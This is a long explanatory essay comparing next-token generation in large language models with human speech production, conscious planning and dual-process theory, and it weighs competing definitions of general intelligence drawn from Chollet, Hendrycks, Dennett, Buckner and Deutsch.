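# Could a large language model be a component of general intelligence? Token generation and conscious planning compared

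## Token generation, conscious planning and what counts as general intelligence

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of writing to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model writes its answer one small piece, or token, at a time, each continuing the text so far. Some people see a similarity to their own speech, because they produce well-formed sentences with no memory of choosing the words. If much of human language works that way, a language model might correspond to the part of a generally intelligent mind that supplies fluent words, while something else sets goals and makes plans. Others think this comparison gives the model too much credit or too little, or assigns it the wrong role. The disagreement is about people as well as machines, and the two sides often use the same words with different meanings.

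### How a model writes a sentence

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The splits need not follow meaning. The older GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models had trouble with long sums.

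Given some text, the model outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The model produces this list in a forward pass, which is one run of the input through all its layers. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), an embedding layer turns each token into a string of numbers, a stack of "transformer blocks" reworks those numbers, and an output layer converts the result into a prediction. Within the blocks, a mechanism called self-attention weighs the other tokens in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" stands for.

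The program around the model then draws one token from the list. This is sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until a special stop token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Take the opening "The train was", with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "late" 0.60, "crowded" 0.30 and "purple" 0.10. After "late" it gives a full stop 0.40, "again" 0.35 and "because" 0.25. After "late again" a full stop has 0.80, and after "crowded" it has 0.90. If the full stop ends the text, three of the possible sentences come out like this:

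| Continuation | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| crowded. | 0.30 × 0.90 | 0.27 |
| late. | 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.24 |
| late again. | 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.80 | 0.168 |

The simplest way to choose, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. Here it produces "late" and then a full stop, which makes a less probable sentence than "The train was crowded." Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable sentence, and people who call token generation blind often have something like this in mind.

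The formula doesn't support that conclusion, though. It is the chain rule of probability, as *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) sets out, and it holds for any distribution over texts, including one that describes the letters of a woman who drafts every sentence in her head before she writes it down. The correct value for "late" is also a sum over every sentence that could begin "The train was late". A model might get that sum right by tracking where sentences tend to go, or from surface statistics without representing any later word. Both methods are compatible with writing one token at a time, and researchers can tell them apart only by looking inside the model.

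A setting called temperature also changes how inventive a model seems, without changing the model itself. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to divide the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "late" rises from 60% to about 78%. At 2, it falls to about 47%, and the probability of "purple" rises from 10% to 19%.

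### What training and written reasoning add

In pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token of existing texts, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the penalty, cross-entropy loss, as a measure of how surprised the model is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In the example, the loss is 0.51 if the next token is "late" and 2.30 if it is "purple". The program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, using trillions of tokens.

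Most models then go through fine-tuning on examples of tasks done well. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) explains that this stage keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller and better set of texts. Reinforcement learning comes next and is a bigger change. The model writes complete answers, people or an automatic checker score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model still produces next-token probabilities, but they are now weighted toward answers that score well and no longer estimate what a human author would have written next.

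Researchers already disagree about how much weight to put on that. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes these later stages and still holds that the finished product is fundamentally a calculator of next-token probabilities. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that developers optimise models to predict the next token, but argue that this description alone leaves out too much. In learning the task, models pick up features such as whether a word is used as a noun or a verb. Knowing what training rewarded is not the same as knowing what mechanism it produced.

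A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. The model still generates tokens in the same loop, but each intermediate result is now part of the input to the next forward pass, which widens what the model can compute. At first, users had to ask for these steps in the prompt. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes this as a learned disposition. Users can now often set the amount of reasoning, from none to high.

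### The bare model and the system around it

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, distinguishes the bare language model from the AI assistant built around it, though the word "LLM" is often used for both. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) calls the bare model the "core component" of the assistant. Given "Twinkle twinkle", the model will most likely continue with "little star", because those words usually follow. To make it converse, developers put a hidden script in front of the user's question, and the model continues it. In the script, a person asks questions and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent answers them.

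Two years later, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) distinguished the model from the systems built around it. Strictly, the model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot adds an inner loop that samples token after token and an outer loop that takes turns with the user. More complex systems can also read images, fetch web pages, run code or steer a robot. Shanahan also corrected readers who thought he had meant that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors in some deep metaphysical sense. His point was about how we use words. In his view, the word "belief" in its ordinary sense applies to things that can check facts in the world, and a simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot to see whether it is full.

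A bare language model trivially cannot act, but an agent can, because it is a system that uses a model to choose actions and carries them out with tools. Drawing conclusions about the model from the agent's success, or dismissing the agent because the bare model is passive, requires further argument.

### Planning, and being able to report it

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest expected value. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a driver reads a roundabout sign, works out which exit to take, and has to remember the choice after passing the sign. Planning is difficult because the possibilities multiply. K options at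 each of N decisions give Kᴺ sequences, so three options over ten decisions make 59,049. Nobody checks them all, and Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, find converging evidence across species that brains look ahead along one path at a time and to a limited depth.

That definition does not require awareness. In conscious planning, which is narrower, a person holds a goal in mind, compares ways to reach it and chooses steps, in a form they could report. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings in which simulated steps follow one another within 40 to 200 milliseconds. They also report a slower process, at about 800 milliseconds a step, that is probably closer to planning as people experience it.

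The philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished two senses of "conscious". A content is access-conscious when it is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like. One of Block's cases was blindsight, in which a patient with brain damage says he saw nothing in part of his visual field, yet guesses correctly when pressed to say whether a line there was vertical or horizontal. The information steers his guess, but he cannot reason with it. Block did not make speech a requirement for access consciousness, since he wanted to allow that chimpanzees could have it, but he thought that reportability was often the best practical guide. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) points out that global workspace theory, on which contents become conscious when the brain broadcasts them widely,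 was developed mainly to explain access.

This lets researchers ask whether information inside a language model is available for report and reasoning without taking a view on whether the model feels anything. But Block's practical guide works less well for language models, because a model trained on millions of human reports of planning can produce such a report whether or not it planned anything.

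### System 1 and System 2

Many writers call quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made these labels famous. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that first comes to mind for the ball is ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, and on the standard account, working it out takes System 2.

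The labels "System 1" and "System 2" group together features that do not always occur together. Stanovich introduced them in 1999 as neutral names, but he and fellow theorist Evans later dropped them because they suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) refer instead to types of processing. Type 1 runs autonomously, without working memory, while Type 2 depends on working memory and supports hypothetical thinking. Other features, such as speed and consciousness, often accompany one type or the other but do not define it. This narrower definition is sensible because six such pairs of features allow 64 combinations, as *Dual Process Theory* (2022) notes, and it is improbable that minds use only two. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) reject even the two-type framework as lacking empirical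 support. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) defends the framework, arguing that the theory never required all the features to align and needs only one contrast between the types.

The experiments raise problems even for the modest version. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews studies in which people answer immediately, under time pressure or while holding other information in memory, and then again after reflection. People who end with the right answer very often gave it the first time. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, such constraints lowered average accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys also points out that the theory sets no threshold, in seconds or effort, between intuition and deliberation. It is still unclear how much logic fast thinking can handle. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems* (2025) finds that it is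 sensitive to logical structure, while *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) finds that it relies on heuristics instead.

Researchers apply the labels even more loosely to machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model System 1 when it answers directly and System 2 when it reasons step by step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls language models "System 2 Machines" because it compares them with models that return a single score in a single pass. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) suggests that even a chain of thought may be System 1 pattern matching in the format of System 2. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) is the most careful, limiting the parallel to observable behaviour and not extending it to the underlying computation. Calling a language model "System 1" is therefore a comparison that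 still needs evidence.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, though newer models have long since overtaken both. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a zero there limits the total to 90%. The paper counts planning as part of reasoning and defines it as devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal, so a good travel itinerary would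 qualify regardless of how it was produced.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what was built into it and how much practice it has had. He gives a formal measure of this efficiency and treats skill as only the output of intelligence. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system could be skilled at any number of tasks while having little intelligence.

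In a 1981 thought experiment, Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up replies that a huge team prepared in advance. Blockhead might do very well on many of the breadth tests, but by Chollet's standard it has almost no intelligence, because it doesn't use experience to gain new skills. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads because they blend patterns from their training into novel text, but they still treat the Blockhead reading as the default hypothesis to rule out.

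Both definitions are open to question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the breadth approach draws on a century of test-building and offers a precise measure, but that adapting and weighting the tests for machines requires judgment. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. The choice of definition affects whether a language model could be a component of general intelligence. Under the breadth definition, a low memory score suggests a missing part, which engineers can try to add. Adding it would help under the learning definition only if the whole system then learned new skills with less practice.

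### What "component" can mean

A component does one job in a larger system, which needs other parts to be generally intelligent. Calling a language model a component of general intelligence could mean three different things. One is that a language model is necessary, so nothing could be generally intelligent without a part that works like one. This claim requires people to have such a part, and a generally intelligent creature without language would refute it.

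A language model might also be sufficient for general intelligence once other parts are added, such as a memory, a planner or a set of tools. This claim must limit what can be added. Otherwise a pocket calculator would also qualify, since a calculator and a human being together are generally intelligent. The more the added parts contribute, the less of the system's intelligence can be attributed to the model.

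The most modest claim is that the model is useful but replaceable, meaning that it does its job well today but another design could do it instead. Similarly, a petrol engine is sufficient to power a car when combined with wheels, steering and the other parts, but it isn't necessary, because an electric motor would also work. Shanahan's phrase "core component" describes how engineers build assistants and doesn't commit him to any of the three claims. A successful agent that contains a language model is evidence that the model is sufficient in this sense, but doesn't show whether it is necessary. Testing whether the model is replaceable requires replacing it with something else.

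The positions divide over these questions:

- Does training on the next token settle what a model does internally, or can it produce a mechanism that looks ahead?
- Does fluent speech arrive without planning, or only without planning that the speaker notices?
- When a model writes out its reasoning, does the text do the work that conscious planning does for a person, or does it only read that way?
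- Does general intelligence require innovation, meaning knowledge or methods that are both new and valuable? Most well-educated adults never produce a discovery, so on the breadth definition the answer looks like no. Chollet's definition requires skills that are new to the learner, which need not be new to the world.
- When a system built around a language model succeeds, how much of the success belongs to the model, and would another part have done as well in its place?

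## The view that a language model resembles the unconscious assembly of speech

The comparison between a language model and a person's own speech rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. People rarely choose the individual words they say.
2. Their sentences seem to arrive already formed, and a speaker sometimes learns what he thinks by hearing himself say it.
3. A language model also produces fluent text without visible deliberation.
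4. A language model may therefore correspond to the part of the mind that assembles speech. A general intelligence would need other parts to check that speech and to plan.

There is good evidence that people do not pick their words one at a time. In *Accessing words in speech production*, the Dutch psycholinguist Levelt (1992) puts ordinary conversation at 120 to 150 words a minute, with bursts of up to twice that speed. In the fastest bursts, at four or five words a second, nobody has time to weigh each word. Levelt estimates that an educated adult has about 30,000 words to choose from, though this could be wrong by a factor of two. Yet in a collection of 200,000 spoken words, researchers found only 86 wrongly chosen words and 105 other slips, or about one error per thousand words. A speaker can reject a word that comes to mind and look for a better one but, according to Levelt, cannot trace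 how the word came to mind.

The idea that speakers start talking before they know what they will say is much older than computers. Levelt's article opens with a remark from 1809 by the writer Heinrich von Kleist, who believed this of many great orators.

### Babbling and autopilot

Robin Hanson's *Better Babblers*, which predates today's kind of language model, treats knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. Hanson, an economist, sorts this knowledge by order: which word is likely to come first, which second word suits it, which third word suits those two, and so on. The same scheme applies to sentences and chapters. Anyone with a large collection of texts can learn the low-order correlations just by counting. But Hanson thinks some human knowledge consists of very high-order correlations that come from "deep" structures of concepts and don't reduce to the low-order kind.

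After eighteen years of marking essays, Hanson believes that the median student mostly learns low-order correlations. Such students know which words to use and which combinations sound good, but most of them get an exam question wrong if understanding the concepts leads to one answer and going by association leads to another. He calls this kind of talk "babbling" and also finds it in small talk, TED talks and pundits speaking outside their subject. He thinks babbling has some meaning, but that an ignorant audience often credits the speaker with more understanding than the speaker has.

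Hanson describes both babbling and understanding as correlations, so the difference between them is one of degree. A machine that kept learning higher-order correlations could move gradually from babbling to understanding. His exam question might show how far it had moved, but knowing that it predicts the next word would not.

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write whole passages in the style of a news story or a novel. Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) discusses samples of its writing, including a press release about the discovery of a herd of unicorns. The scientist in the story names them "Ovid's Unicorn" after "their distinctive horn", which has nothing to do with Ovid, and in the next sentence the animals have four horns. Constantin noticed these errors when she read carefully, but says she would have missed them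 if she had skimmed. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. In her view, OpenAI had built a machine that could "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot", meaning that people who weren't concentrating could mistake its writing for a person's.

Constantin also drew on her experience interviewing job applicants. Nearly all seemed bright, yet most could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who could seemed no brighter in conversation. She suspected that machine learning had mastered effortless pattern recognition but generally could not yet do effortful attention or explicit reasoning. A reply under the essay, apparently hers, adds that unfocused people "are probably doing something very similar to a bot".

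Most of this evidence is about reading, however. A reader who misses the extra horns shows how little attention skimming takes, but not how people write real press releases. The reader may also be repairing the text without noticing, as people do when they miss a repeated "the". In the comments under the essay, several readers said they could usually tell how clever someone was from a casual chat, and Constantin conceded that she had probably overestimated how universal her own experience was. Another reader thought that most people do have deep structure in their thinking but keep it informal. If that's right, the essay's title goes too far, since someone who can't add fractions may still run a farm with a good deal of foresight.

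### The next good-enough thought

*What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* (Raemon, 2020) extends the comparison from speech to thought. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong and is neither a neuroscientist nor a machine-learning researcher, wondered whether he was much different from GPT-2. It seemed to him that he mostly predicted the next thing he would say by crude association and then said it.

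He describes his thinking as two processes. In "Find the Next 'Good Enough' Thought", a few concepts close to the last one come to mind, and he takes any that seems likely to lead somewhere useful. If none does, he gives up or starts an effortful search, which may lead to a better way of searching, such as listing hypotheses or asking a friend. Meanwhile, "Check for Badness" periodically checks whether a recent thought was sloppy, would get him into trouble, or would be a weak basis for further thoughts.

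To see whether deliberate thinking was any different, Raemon changed the numbers in the bat-and-ball problem. The two now cost $2.25 together, and the bat costs $2.00 more than the ball. The price that came to mind was 25 cents, which he suspected was wrong. He then remembered that this was algebra. With X as the price of the ball in dollars,

X + (X + 2) = 2.25, so 2X = 0.25 and X = 0.125,

or twelve and a half cents. Once he had remembered to do the maths, he noticed, each step came by quick association. The slow and tiring part had been finding an example of deliberate thinking to try.

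Raemon also explains how the checking might develop. A toddler sees a hot stove, touches it and gets hurt. The next time, the thought of touching it brings up the memory of pain, and he does something else. Eventually the idea of touching the stove stops coming up. A mother's shouting has the same effect. As an adult, Raemon gets the same effect from imagining his colleagues' complaints when he is about to write bad code.

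Constantin and Raemon disagree more than they seem to about how much the rest of the mind contributes. Constantin thinks the missing part is explicit reasoning, and that a person who isn't using it doesn't count as a general intelligence. Raemon thinks very little is missing. A mathematician friend told him that most people do recombine their neighbours' ideas, but that civilisation also needs some people who think with models of the world. Raemon agreed that something more goes into proofs and skyscrapers, but added, "I don't think it's all that much more." If he's right, the process that resembles a language model accounts for most of general intelligence, and calling it one component among several understates its role.

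### Speech without a central author

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a theory of speech with no inner author almost thirty years earlier, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He starts from a blueprint of the speaker that Levelt had published two years before, in which a "Conceptualizer" decides on a message, a "Formulator" finds the words and grammar, and further machinery turns them into sound. Dennett worries that if the Conceptualizer's message already specifies what to say, most of the composing is over before the model of speech begins, and we still need to know how the Conceptualizer composed the message. Putting a smaller speaker inside the Conceptualizer would raise the same question about that speaker.

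Dennett sketches the opposite extreme, which he calls Pandemonium. Many simple processes, nicknamed "word-demons", produce scraps of language in parallel. Others shape the scraps into phrases and sentences, which compete. In his example, a man wants to insult someone. "I'm going to knock your teeth down your throat!" forms but goes unspoken, and "Your feet are too big!" wins by default. Normally, Dennett writes, "the speaker gets no preview" and finds out what he is saying when his audience does. People sometimes rehearse a sentence silently, mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences. The speaker's intention may even form during the competition. Dennett's example is Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he hadn't known he loved Lady Ottoline Morrell until he heard himself telling her so.

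A language model partly resembles this process, because its next-token probabilities are a kind of contest between words and it doesn't need to be given a finished thought to express. But Dennett's competitors include whole sentences, which can lose after they have formed, while a sampled token stays in the text. His word-demons also respond to other processes that carry what the speaker sees, feels and wants, whereas a bare language model has only the preceding text.

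Dennett's theory of speech is the closest to the analogy, but even it includes a little planning ahead. He does not think that people speak by designing and executing one word at a time. Drawing on Levelt, he points out that English speakers say "sixTEEN" on its own but "SIXteen dollars" when the noun follows. To get the stress right, the speaker's brain must have some information about the next word before he reaches it.

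Dennett still gives the role of author to the whole person, "of which the language-producing system is itself a proper part". That fits the view that speech assembly is a component. It gives less support to the view that engineers should add a separate planner, because in his account no single part of the person does the planning.

Dennett admitted that the evidence for Pandemonium was thin. If words help to shape the message, how easily a word comes to mind should affect what people decide to say. Levelt had reviewed experiments that looked for this effect and did not find it. Dennett was surprised, but replied that a task like describing a picture as fast as possible may leave no room for using language creatively.

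Dennett also drew evidence from jargon aphasia, a condition caused by brain damage in which patients talk fluently but make little sense. When asked how he was, one patient replied with a stream of words about cricket, England and Scottish battles. Dennett took such cases as a sign that the brain can produce what sounds like speech without coherent direction.

When GPT-3 came out in 2020, it wrote fluently without quite making sense, which reminded some people of a patient with Wernicke's aphasia, the broader condition that includes jargon aphasia. On the usual simplified account, damage to Wernicke's area, towards the back of the brain's language regions, leaves speech fluent but removes much of its meaning, while damage to Broca's area, further forward, leaves meaningful words in broken sentences. But GPT-3 already made more sense than patients with Wernicke's aphasia do. These patients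 also have perceptions and aims, and Dennett describes them as having normal intelligence. Their speech shows that fluency can survive the loss of sense, but not that healthy speech works by predicting the next word.

### From similar output to a similar process

A pianist and a player piano can perform the same waltz, but that doesn't show that they produce it in the same way. Inferring how people talk from how a language model writes has the same weakness. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if a person wrote what language models write, we would assume that she wanted to help and believed that her words answered the question. If similar output were enough to show a similar process, we could just as well conclude that the model has wants and beliefs.

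The phrase "without deliberation" is also a problem because it describes different things in the two cases. A person who says that his sentences come without deliberation is reporting what he notices in himself, whereas we say it of a model based on what we see on a screen. Someone listening to a fluent speaker sees no deliberation either, even if the speaker spent the whole morning preparing. A fair comparison would be between what happens inside the person and what happens inside the model, and the samples that impressed Constantin and Raemon don't show either one.

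That comparison requires knowing how people plan speech, which introspection can't show. "Introspection is largely useless in the study of lexical access," Levelt writes, referring to how speakers retrieve words. A speaker who notices no plan may still have one, and the stress on "sixteen" suggests that speakers often do, at least over short distances. Finding out how far ahead they plan takes experiments. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some experiments suggest that people can start a sentence before its last words are ready.

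Raemon's report deserves particular caution because he was looking for associations when he found them. He sensibly asked his readers to describe their own thinking, but even a hundred such reports would cover only the part of thinking that people can observe.

Brain research is a better source. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) profiles Ev Fedorenko, who has spent 15 years gathering evidence that the brain has a distinct language network, which stores the links between words and their meanings. The article raises the possibility that this network "behaves something like an LLM". If language does have its own network, it is reasonable to treat language as a component of general intelligence, but the network need not generate words the way a language model does.

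The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz thinks a language model resembles the unconscious assembly of speech. In his view, people ordinarily learn language through what is essentially next-token learning without the explicit training formula, and a speaker chooses each unit from the context so far, within the limits of attention and memory. One of his readers accepted that language might be independent of other mental systems, but not that it works by generating each unit from the previous ones. The reader was right to separate these claims, because a patient who loses language but can still reason is evidence that language and reasoning are separate, but her case doesn't show whether her brain used to predict the next word.

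### What GPT-2 lacked

Constantin and Raemon were describing GPT-2, which is now more than seven years old, and most of the gaps they named have closed. Current models seldom give an animal one horn and then four within two sentences. Careful reading exposed GPT-2's text at once, but it no longer reliably distinguishes a model's press release from a person's.

Explicit reasoning is no longer beyond machine learning either. Reasoning models now write out their steps without being asked. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* (2025) describes an early case in which a version of GPT-3 got 17.7% of a set of arithmetic problems right, then 78.7% when researchers added a short phrase encouraging step-by-step reasoning. The model was the same, so its failures were partly due to how people were using it. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds* makes the general point that failing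 at a task does not show that a model lacks the ability. It is responding to a paper by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues on separating language from thought in these models, but the point also applies to Constantin's unicorns.

Raemon's main complaint was that, as far as he knew, nothing punished GPT-2 for a sloppy thought or rewarded it for a good one. He thought this was why it could not learn rules such as considering several hypotheses before settling on one. He wondered whether anyone had trained a model on Reddit posts with a separate reward for the votes a passage would get. Reinforcement learning now does something similar by rewarding whole answers. It also resembles his story about the stove, because a move that keeps turning out badly becomes less likely. Reasoning models now often try a second approach or correct an earlier step as they write. Engineers have also added separate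 checkers, and Buckner describes one system that raised GPT-4's score on an arithmetic puzzle from 7.3% to 74%.

Raemon's guess that GPT-2 needed longer to learn things than people do is one that still holds for today's models. They train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any child hears. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, that is a serious shortcoming.

The way the other gaps closed is a problem for the original argument, which concluded that the model supplies the words and other parts do the checking. In a reasoning model, much of the checking comes from the same network that writes the words. Raemon had allowed for this. He wrote that he would not be surprised if GPT-2 turned out to be only a System 1, or if it developed a System 2 when made larger and trained more. The comparison with unconscious speech suited GPT-2 fairly well, but it is at best incomplete for a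 model that writes a page of working and then rejects half of it.

### The model as inner speech

The philosopher Cameron Buckner also regards the language model as a component, but he proposes that it could do what inner speech does for people, a role much closer to conscious thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* describes inner speech as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language and often available to introspection. By contrast, people can't observe how they find their words.

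Buckner takes the idea from developmental psychology. Young children often talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation, which children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems, and that it turned first into muttering and then into silent speech. For example, a rhyme about rabbit ears helps a child who is learning to tie her shoes to remember the order of the steps, attend to the right loop and keep the goal in mind. Adults seem to use language in a similar way. Buckner cites experiments in which people had to find their bearings by combining the shape of a space with other cues, and did worse while repeating unrelated sentences.

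Buckner doesn't think a bare language model could be a whole mind. He calls it an "agent smoothie" because it learns from millions of writers and has no single point of view. It also lacks lasting memories of its own life, stable goals and a body. But he thinks a model's output could coordinate other modules, such as vision, memory and motor control, because they could all exchange information in ordinary sentences. The model would produce one token at a time, so it would be slow and serial compared with modules working in parallel. For Buckner, that makes it resemble System 2, whereas Constantin saw effortless pattern recognition in the same kind of model.

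The analogies to the unconscious assembly of speech and to inner speech may describe different parts of the process. People don't consciously pick the words of their inner speech, but they can use those words to think once they appear. Similarly, a language model that writes a chain of thought assembles each token out of the user's sight and then works from the text so far. On this reading, the forward pass corresponds to the assembly of speech and the written text to inner speech. The two analogies are then compatible, although this doesn't show that either is correct.

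Buckner himself raises the most obvious difficulty, which is that some people report an almost constant inner monologue and others report hardly any. He cites a study by Nedergaard and Lupyan in which people with less inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not significantly worse at switching between tasks or mastering abstract visual categories. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several, alongside mental images, talking aloud and counting on one's fingers. He still calls language models "crucial components" of general intelligences, but people who reason well with hardly any inner speech are evidence that a general intelligence could do without a language model in this role.

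## The view that generation without innovation is not general intelligence

Constantin, Raemon and Buckner disagree about which part of the mind a language model resembles. Other critics think a system could write perfectly and still lack whatever makes intelligence general. For example, a language model trained on every medical text from before 1840 could write faultless papers on how bad air causes cholera, because most doctors believed that at the time. More texts of the same kind would make the papers more fluent, but nothing in the training would reward the model for concluding that cholera spreads through water, as the London doctor John Snow argued in 1849.

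On this view, general intelligence matters most where existing knowledge runs out or is wrong. A system that only produces more of what it has learned may handle thousands of tasks, but only kinds that people have already worked out how to do. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, an essay from the AI podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, contrasts mechanically recombining old material with understanding it well enough to discover something new. These critics can still accept a language model as a component, but they would say that it lacks the part that makes the whole system intelligent.

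### Creating new explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, has long argued that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes someone watching another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate this in a new place with different wood, the watcher has to guess what the groove is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the watcher also has to criticise them and come up with better ones. Deutsch takes this account of knowledge as conjecture followed by criticism from the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch adds that updating the probabilities of existing guesses is not enough, because the right guess may not be among them.

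The Deep Dish's *Book Review* of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* summarises his view that a mind either can create explanations or can't, and that one that can has no limit on what it can explain. A program that knows more each year would therefore not be getting any closer to general intelligence. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points Deutsch made in a talk.

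Deutsch's main example is chess. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves that are likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Its goals would be ideas like any others, which it could create and revise. Deutsch concludes that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Pre-training and reinforcement learning both train a model to meet a testable objective, so if he is right, neither could produce a general intelligence.

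But Deutsch's own account of human evolution makes that conclusion hard to accept. He thinks evolution favoured early human brains because they preserved culture through imitation, not because they innovated, since hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, creativity came with imitation because nobody can copy complicated new behaviour without understanding what it is for. Pre-training also rewards imitation of human culture, on a huge scale. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that no AI could imitate new and complex behaviour, but today's models can often follow an unfamiliar procedure after reading a description of it. He could reply that they are only "aping", his term for copying without understanding. But he also holds that aping works only for behaviour of very limited complexity, so either models understand some of what they copy or aping can go much further than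 he thought.

### The efficiency of acquiring skill

Chollet's case doesn't depend on explanations. It rests on his definition of intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring new skills. His full formula weights different tasks and averages over different courses of practice. Without those refinements, the score for a system that learns one task to a given standard is:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

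Generalisation difficulty, built-in knowledge and experience are all amounts of information, relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program, from 0 to 1, that a learner could not get from the shortest solution to the practice cases. Built-in knowledge and experience count only to the extent that they are relevant to the task.

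Suppose two programs learn the same unfamiliar card game and end up winning equally often. With invented numbers, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5:

| Program | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 |

Someone playing against the two programs would notice no difference, but A is five times as efficient. If the test contained only hands the programs had already practised, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, so both would score zero however well they played. This expresses the complaint about generation without innovation mathematically.

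No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real systems. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, as a practical substitute. It's also unclear even roughly how a language model would score. Most pre-training text has nothing to do with card games and would not count, so a model that learned a new game from one page of rules might score quite well.

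### Extending one's own concepts

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, also thinks that generality is all or nothing. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) describes generality as the ability to form new concepts and immediately use them to solve problems. For example, people see a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market. A market follows different rules from a single trader, so someone who forms the concept of a market also has to work out how to reason with it.

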